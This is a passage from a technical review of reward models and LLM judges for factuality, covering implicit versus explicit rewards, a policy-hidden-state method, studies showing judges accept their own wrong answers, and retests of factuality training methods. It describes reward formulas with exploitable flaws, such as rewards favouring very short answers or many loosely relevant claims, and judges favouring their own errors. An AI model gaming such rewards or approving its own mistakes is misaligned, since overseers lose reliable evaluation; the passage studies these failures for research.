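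The results for new wording fit the theory. But the explicit rewards also lost almost 9 points when the chat answers were paraphrased or translated, so they still depend partly on surface cues. The theory also doesn't explain why implicit rewards trained on chat did 10 points better than explicit ones on mathematics and code. That result suggests an explicit head is not always the better way to use the base model's abilities.

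Razin and colleagues tested three other explanations for the gap. One is that an implicit reward model must also learn to write good answers, which is often harder than recognising them. They proved that such a model can separate correct answers from incorrect ones by a margin δ while its total probability of producing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 7.4. A model that produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore learn to score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still produce a correct answer only about seven times in a billion.

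An experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, gave the same result. The implicit reward model recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, but produced no valid routes. This is an extreme case of the gap between producing and recognising answers that Davidson and colleagues found for facts.

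The other two explanations are that the implicit reward uses hidden states from the middle of the answer and that it subtracts the starting model's log probability. To test these, the researchers trained explicit rewards on intermediate hidden states and implicit rewards without the subtraction. Neither difference accounted for the gap.

The harmful-advice experiment partly fits this account. When Puri and Prakash trained ordinary language models on the same pairs with DPO, Llama favoured harmful answers in 67–71% of pairs and Qwen in about 30%, both well below the rates for the two reward models. An explicit reward may spread a new preference, whether for accuracy or for harm, more widely because it generalises through hidden states. However, the reward models had already been through extensive preference training, so the reward head was not the only difference.

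### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method for giving a reward model information that it may lack but the policy has. While the policy trains, an added attention module combines the policy's last-layer hidden states for each answer with the reward model's final hidden state. Of the reward model's parts, only this module and the reward head are trained further. Each training pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a group written by the policy, so the method needs no new human labels.

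On UltraFeedback test pairs, the original reward model was 72.3% accurate. Adding the policy's hidden states without training the new module lowered this to 68–69%. After training, accuracy reached 77.4% with a Qwen2.5-3B policy and 78.6% with a Llama 3 8B policy. The policies improved too. These are the Llama policy's win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, with a correction for answer length:

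| Reward used to train the policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original reward model, unchanged | 28.4% |
| Policy's hidden states added, new module untrained | 24.4% |
| Random noise in place of the policy's hidden states | 25.4% |
| Extra preference training beforehand | 30.5% |
| Only the reward head updated during training | 31.0% |
| Full method | 34.5% |

The noise result indicates that the hidden states contain useful information. Updating the head alone accounts for 2.6 of the 6.1 points gained, so up to 3.5 points may come from the policy's hidden states and the module that processes them.

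Huang and colleagues attribute the gain from the policy's hidden states partly to better tracking of the policy as it changes and partly to a deeper understanding of the answers. The hidden states seem unlikely to have helped mainly by supplying facts the reward model lacked. The reward model has 8 billion parameters and the Qwen policy only 3 billion, and smaller models generally store fewer facts. Yet the Qwen policy's hidden states raised the reward model's accuracy by 5.1 points, close to the 6.3 points from the larger Llama policy. Training on the reward model's own rankings also can't correct a fact that it gets wrong in every answer.

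The evidence for tracking is also incomplete. Other language models wrote the UltraFeedback answers, so higher accuracy on them doesn't show that the reward model has adapted to the policy's latest writing. It may instead have adapted to UltraFeedback, which also supplied the training prompts.

Two more experiments could separate the explanations. One would give the reward model hidden states from a frozen copy of the starting policy. If the gain remained, it would not depend on tracking the policy's changes. The other would measure the truth effect on facts that the policy knows and the reward model's base does not. If the effect were larger on those facts, but not on facts that neither model knows, that would be good evidence that the policy's hidden states supply knowledge the reward model's base lacks.

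### Does a more knowledgeable base model help?

If reward models use what their base models know, a more knowledgeable base should produce better factuality scores from the same preference data. The comparisons that come closest to testing this change the whole base model and don't measure its knowledge. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on factuality by 6.3 points with the Tulu data and 1.9 points with the Skywork data. Those built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, which comes from the same pretrained weights as the Llama model, scored within about a point of the Llama-based ones on both datasets. This would be expected if pretraining mattered more than later fine-tuning, but three base models are too few to establish that.

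Of the two Skywork V2 models that Puri and Prakash started from, the Llama version also scored higher on factuality, at 84.4% compared with 80.1% for the Qwen3 version. Both were trained on a collection of 26 million preference pairs. But the Llama version led in every other category too, including by 15.9 points on following precise instructions. Its lead on factuality could therefore reflect a generally better starting model or training settings that suited it, rather than more factual knowledge.

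A cleaner test would give two copies of one base model different knowledge. The experimenter could invent two sets of facts, as Davidson and colleagues did, and teach set A to the first copy and set B to the second. Both copies would then train on identical preference pairs that mention neither set. Suppose the resulting truth effects were:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy taught set A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
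| Copy taught set B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The first copy's truth effect is 0.7 higher on the facts it learned than on the facts the other copy learned, and the second copy's is 0.5 higher. One set being easier can't explain the average advantage of 0.6, because each copy learned a different set. The preference data can't explain it either, because they are the same for both copies.

The teaching texts should also mention the false versions, for example as rumours that turned out to be wrong, to make it easier to match the test answers for probability. Repeating the reward training with 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 pairs would show whether inherited facts lose influence with more preference data, as the preference for love or freedom partly did.

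## Whether judge and policy make the same mistakes

A reward model that judges answers with the policy's knowledge should accept the policy's errors more often than other models' errors. Suppose a base model has wrongly learned that Google owns Beats Music. A policy built on it will give that answer, and a reward model that retrieves the same claim will not penalize it. If an unrelated model answers "Spotify", the answer conflicts with what the reward model retrieves, so the score should fall. Testing this requires only answers and verdicts, so it also works on models whose weights are private.

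### Measuring the excess with an odds ratio

Every answer in the test is wrong, so every acceptance is a mistake. The odds of acceptance are the number of errors a judge accepts divided by the number it rejects. Here are some invented results:

| Judge | Accepts the policy's errors | Accepts another model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Built on the policy's base | 80% (odds 4) | 60% (odds 1.5) |
| Unrelated to both writers | 50% (odds 1) | 40% (odds 0.67) |

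On the policy's errors, the related judge's odds are four times the unrelated judge's. But the related judge is more lenient with everyone. On the other model's errors, its odds are already 2.25 times as high. Dividing by this figure removes the general leniency:

odds ratio = (4 / 1) / (1.5 / 0.67) = 4 / 2.25 ≈ 1.78

The division also corrects for how convincing the errors are. Both judges accept the policy's errors more readily than other models' errors, possibly because strong generators make more consistent mistakes. If leniency and plausibility fully explained the judges' acceptance rates, the ratio would be 1. Percentages would work less well, because a judge that accepts 95% of other models' errors can accept at most 5 percentage points more of the policy's.

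A scalar reward model outputs only a score, not a label of correct or incorrect. An experimenter can count a wrong answer as accepted when it scores higher than a correct answer to the same question written in a similar style.

### Six models judging one another's errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on six small open models that answer questions about medical images. The models gave 20,394 wrong answers across five datasets. Each model then judged all of these answers, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them, which produced 122,364 judgements. The models were poor judges, accepting about seven in ten of their own wrong answers.

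The researchers estimated the excess with a logistic regression:

log odds of acceptance = judge + writer + dataset + own + question and answer effects

The judge term accounts for how lenient each judge is overall, and the writer term accounts for how convincing each model's errors are. The "own" term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and it has a separate value for each judge. Raising e to that value gives the odds ratio.

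A judge might simply prefer its own answers, right or wrong. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models' answers:

| Judge | Odds ratio for its own errors | Extra acceptance, wrong answers | Extra acceptance, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
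| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

All six odds ratios are well above 1. If a judge accepts half of comparable errors by other models, it accepts about 70% of its own at a ratio of 2.32 and about 90% at a ratio of 8.53.

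The second experiment makes the cause less clear. On average, the models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 points stronger when those answers were wrong, but without Gemma-4 the average for the other five is 3.3 points. MedGemma has the highest odds ratio, yet it favoured its own correct answers as much as its wrong ones.

This control may be too strict, though. The judge knows most of the facts in its own correct answers, but other models' correct answers include some it doesn't know. Shared knowledge would therefore also produce some preference for its own correct answers, and subtracting that preference removes part of the effect under study.

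Jin and colleagues do not determine the cause. Their models may also have misread the same image twice, an error that doesn't involve stored facts. The study is therefore good evidence that a model tends to accept its own errors, but only weak evidence that reward models use the policy's factual knowledge.

### Models that agree with themselves

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how well ten language models' judgments agreed with what they generated, using 491 concepts. In one test, a model wrote an example of a concept and then judged whether it was valid. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 on this test but 0.60 when they judged a list of examples.

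The researchers then checked whether models repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions. Shared faulty knowledge would produce this pattern, because a model that applies the same misunderstanding as both policy and judge will agree with its own wrong answers.

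But the pattern held only between models. Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept, and the regression coefficient fell from 1.12 to 0.15. The result therefore rests on ten models that differ in many other ways. It also became much weaker when the researchers left out a test of whether a model endorses its own answer when the reasoning behind it is incomplete, so some models may simply approve of most things.

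### Other reasons for sharing a mistake

Models with no common base also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The correlation was higher for accurate models and for those with the same developer or base architecture. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. Under the standard formula for equally correlated judges, n judges with correlation ρ are worth

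n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. An "unrelated" judge in the odds-ratio test will therefore share some of the policy's errors as well, which makes the ratio smaller than it should be. Using several such judges from different developers reduces the risk that one unusual comparison decides the result.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made many of the same grading errors. It lists possible explanations, including shared training material, overly literal reading and conventions missing from the grading instructions, but its data cannot distinguish between them.

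When the judge and policy are built on the same base model, familiar phrasing can also lead them to have more mistakes in common. Both models assign high probability to the policy's wording, so a score that follows probability will favour the policy's errors.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, predicted errors from the probability a second model assigned to the tokens of the first model's answer. In their example, Llama 3 8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, but Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, this measure predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage depends on the task, and for some pairs of models on TriviaQA, the first model's own uncertainty worked better.

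An experimenter can test whether phrasing causes the excess by having an unrelated model reword every wrong answer without changing the claim. If the odds ratio then falls to 1, phrasing was probably the cause. The experimenter could also train reward models from two different base models on the same preference pairs, and collect errors from a policy built on each base. Using the same pairs would make it less likely that different style preferences explain the result.

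### Scores for facts the model does not know

A base model can learn a fact wrongly, such as who owns Beats Music, but it has no knowledge of many obscure facts. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that reward models give answers about such facts a default score that depends on the reward models' training data.

One study trained reward models from Llama 2 7B to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For familiar questions, half the training answers were correct. For unfamiliar questions, which the base model could not answer, one dataset contained only correct answers and another only incorrect ones. On unfamiliar test questions, models trained on the first dataset gave scores close to 1 and models trained on the second close to 0, whether or not the answer was correct.

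The loss encourages this because a model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones does best by predicting the average label. If 70% of the unfamiliar training answers are correct, the best constant prediction is 0.7.

Kang and colleagues then used reward models to train policies to write biographies and plot summaries. An automated fact-checker supplied the training labels, giving 2 points for each true claim and taking off 3 for each false one. The standard reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5, which can include true claims that Llama has no means of checking. The "conservative" one learned from Llama's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims are mostly false. The table gives the share of true claims in the policies' answers:

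| Training of the policy | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The standard reward model greatly overrated unfamiliar answers, while the conservative one did not, and the policy trained with it made far fewer false claims without losing true ones. It helped here that the reward model and the policy shared the same base model, because the claims unfamiliar to the reward model were usually ones the policy had made up.

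A reward model can therefore make a policy more accurate just by giving unfamiliar claims low scores, even if it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. In an ordinary reward model, the score for unfamiliar claims presumably depends on whether raters preferred answers full of details unfamiliar to the base model. Kang and colleagues used correctness labels and a model from 2023, so this score needs to be measured for each reward model.

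A reward model that scores answers highly by default will accept errors about unknown facts from any source. The most useful items for a shared-error test are therefore questions to which the base model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

### Answering or reasoning before judging

Writing an answer before judging helps only if the judge recalls the right fact. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and had each model answer the question again without seeing its earlier attempt. Only 8% of the new answers were correct, and about 76% repeated the old error or were compatible with it.

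Answering the question first made the models worse judges. When they accepted an answer only if it matched their own new answer, their average acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from about 73% to 90%. Balanced accuracy fell from 55.5% to 52.6%, where 50% is chance.

A narrower check worked better. The researchers had the model produce a rival answer and write a neutral question that would distinguish the two answers. The model then answered that question from the image without seeing either answer, and its response determined which one to keep. Acceptance of wrong answers fell to 39.5%, and balanced accuracy rose to 61.2%.

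Seeing the question can mislead a judge in text tasks as well. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a judge look for errors in short answers from the HaluEval dataset. It wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest that the judge used the question to form its own answer, which it then treated as a reference. This explanation is tentative because the two prompts also differed in wording.

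Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a generative reward model to use both documents and its own knowledge. For each sentence of an answer, the model first judges whether the supplied documents support it, then reasons about what that implies, and then decides whether the sentence is correct. In one example, the question is when George Orwell wrote *1984*. According to the document, the novel was published in 1949, and the answer is that Orwell wrote it in 1949. The answer seems to match the document, but according to the paper, he wrote it in 1948.

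The researchers used questions from a Chinese search engine and compared five models. F1 combines the share of incorrect sentences that a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

| Reward model | F1 on incorrect sentences | Identifies the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Process reward model | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Checks support, no reasoning | 0.324 | 34.8% |
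| Checks support, then reasons | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| Same, with reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

Reasoning raised F1 by only about 0.015, and all five models perform poorly. About 87% of the answers in the dataset are correct, and if the same share of sentences is correct, flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 0.23.

The small gain may not come from recall. Training may have taught the model new facts as well as a way of reasoning, because the human annotators could search the web before writing the explanations it learned from.

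### Rewards based on what the base model knows

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a reward from the base model's own claims. For each question, they sample eight answers from the base model, split them into separate claims and check each claim against Wikipedia. The supported claims form a checklist for that question. They also train a truthfulness reward model on the supported and refuted claims, and use it to score individual claims in the policy's answers.

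If an answer states six of a checklist's ten facts correctly, contradicts two and omits two, its recall reward is 6/10 and its precision reward is 6/8. The full reward combines these with the truthfulness scores, a general preference reward, a penalty for excessive length and a check on format. Computing it requires no search while the policy trains.

This reward uses Wikipedia to determine which of the base model's claims count, so it does not simply copy the base model's knowledge. If the base model says in all eight samples that Google owns Beats Music, the claim still stays off the checklist and, if Wikipedia refutes it, becomes an example of a false claim. For facts outside the training data, the truthfulness model has to rely on what it has learned, so judge and policy could again make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues report consistent gains in factuality for Qwen2.5 models with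 7 to 32 billion parameters. These gains show that the reward is useful, but they don't show which knowledge it uses.

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead estimate whether the model knows the answer to each question. They sample six answers and check whether any is right and whether all six mean the same thing. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, plus a bonus or penalty between −2 and 2 that depends on these two checks.

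The formula adds the same bonus to every answer to a question, so a correct answer always scores exactly 1 more than an incorrect one, whether or not the model knows the fact. The formula therefore gives the policy no extra reason to admit ignorance, though a reward model trained to predict these totals may behave differently.

### Judges with outside evidence

Kumar and colleagues also measured how much judges gain from a source document. They used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, in which people had labelled whether a document supports each claim. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the document did far better than the best judge without it, even though the most expensive model costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

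These figures understate how useful a judge's own knowledge is. The labels record whether a document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A judge may have learned that Apple owns Beats Music and still be unable to tell whether a particular article supports that claim.

HaluEval's questions are a fairer test of factual judging because each has one correct answer. Given only the question and the answer being judged, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645. Adding a relevant passage raised it to 0.852, and adding the correct answer instead raised it to 0.919.

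A reference is less helpful when many answers are acceptable. These are one judge's results on sentences from news summaries:

| Evidence given to the judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.565 |
| A correct reference summary | 0.552 |
| The original article | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 |

Given the reference summary as well as the article, the judge flagged 70% of correct sentences as errors, up from 31% with the article alone. Kumar and colleagues think it treated true details as errors when the reference left them out. In another test, giving the judge an unrelated document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With only the most relevant 11% of the right source, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors, although false alarms rose slightly.

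To help explain an own-error excess, an experimenter could also give the judges a passage that settles each question and recompute the odds ratio. The excess should shrink more if it came from shared false knowledge than if it came from a preference for the policy's phrasing.

### Factuality rewards that measure something else

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retested five methods for making language models more factual, including FAITH. They trained each one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used the same benchmarks for all of them:

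| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA questions declined | Claims per biography | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 41.6% | 3.4% | 81.2% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 3.2% | 85.1% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 3.2% | 81.3% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 3.2% | 82.2% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 5.2% | 41.4% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
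| FAITH | 17.0% | 4.9% | 0% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

None of the methods brought a substantial improvement. FAITH has the highest share of supported claims in biographies only because it makes very few claims. Its training favours very short answers, because the examples are short reference answers and the reward counts an answer as correct if the reference contains it.

FactGRPO's reward has the opposite bias, toward answers with more claims. Its main term is S / (1 + T), where T is the number of claims and S is the number that evidence supports. If 60% of the claims are supported, an answer with five claims earns 3/6 = 0.50 and one with twenty earns 12/21 ≈ 0.57. Supported claims count in full even if they don't address the question, and a separate relevance term does little to offset this. The trained model did not make more claims than the original, so the incentive had not led to longer answers.

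KnowRL's reward also failed, but for a different reason. Parts of it depend on special tags and Wikipedia page titles, which free-form questions and answers don't contain, so those parts gave the policy no useful signal. The researchers also scored every method's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward ranked the original model's answers above those of the model trained with that reward.

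These results don't establish how well the methods work at full scale, because Amatya and colleagues trained small adapters instead of all the weights, ran each method once and gave FactGRPO a tenth of its published training. But the flaws in the formulas don't depend on the amount of training. Experimenters can look for similar flaws by adding true but irrelevant claims to an answer, or cutting it to a single word, and checking how the reward changes.
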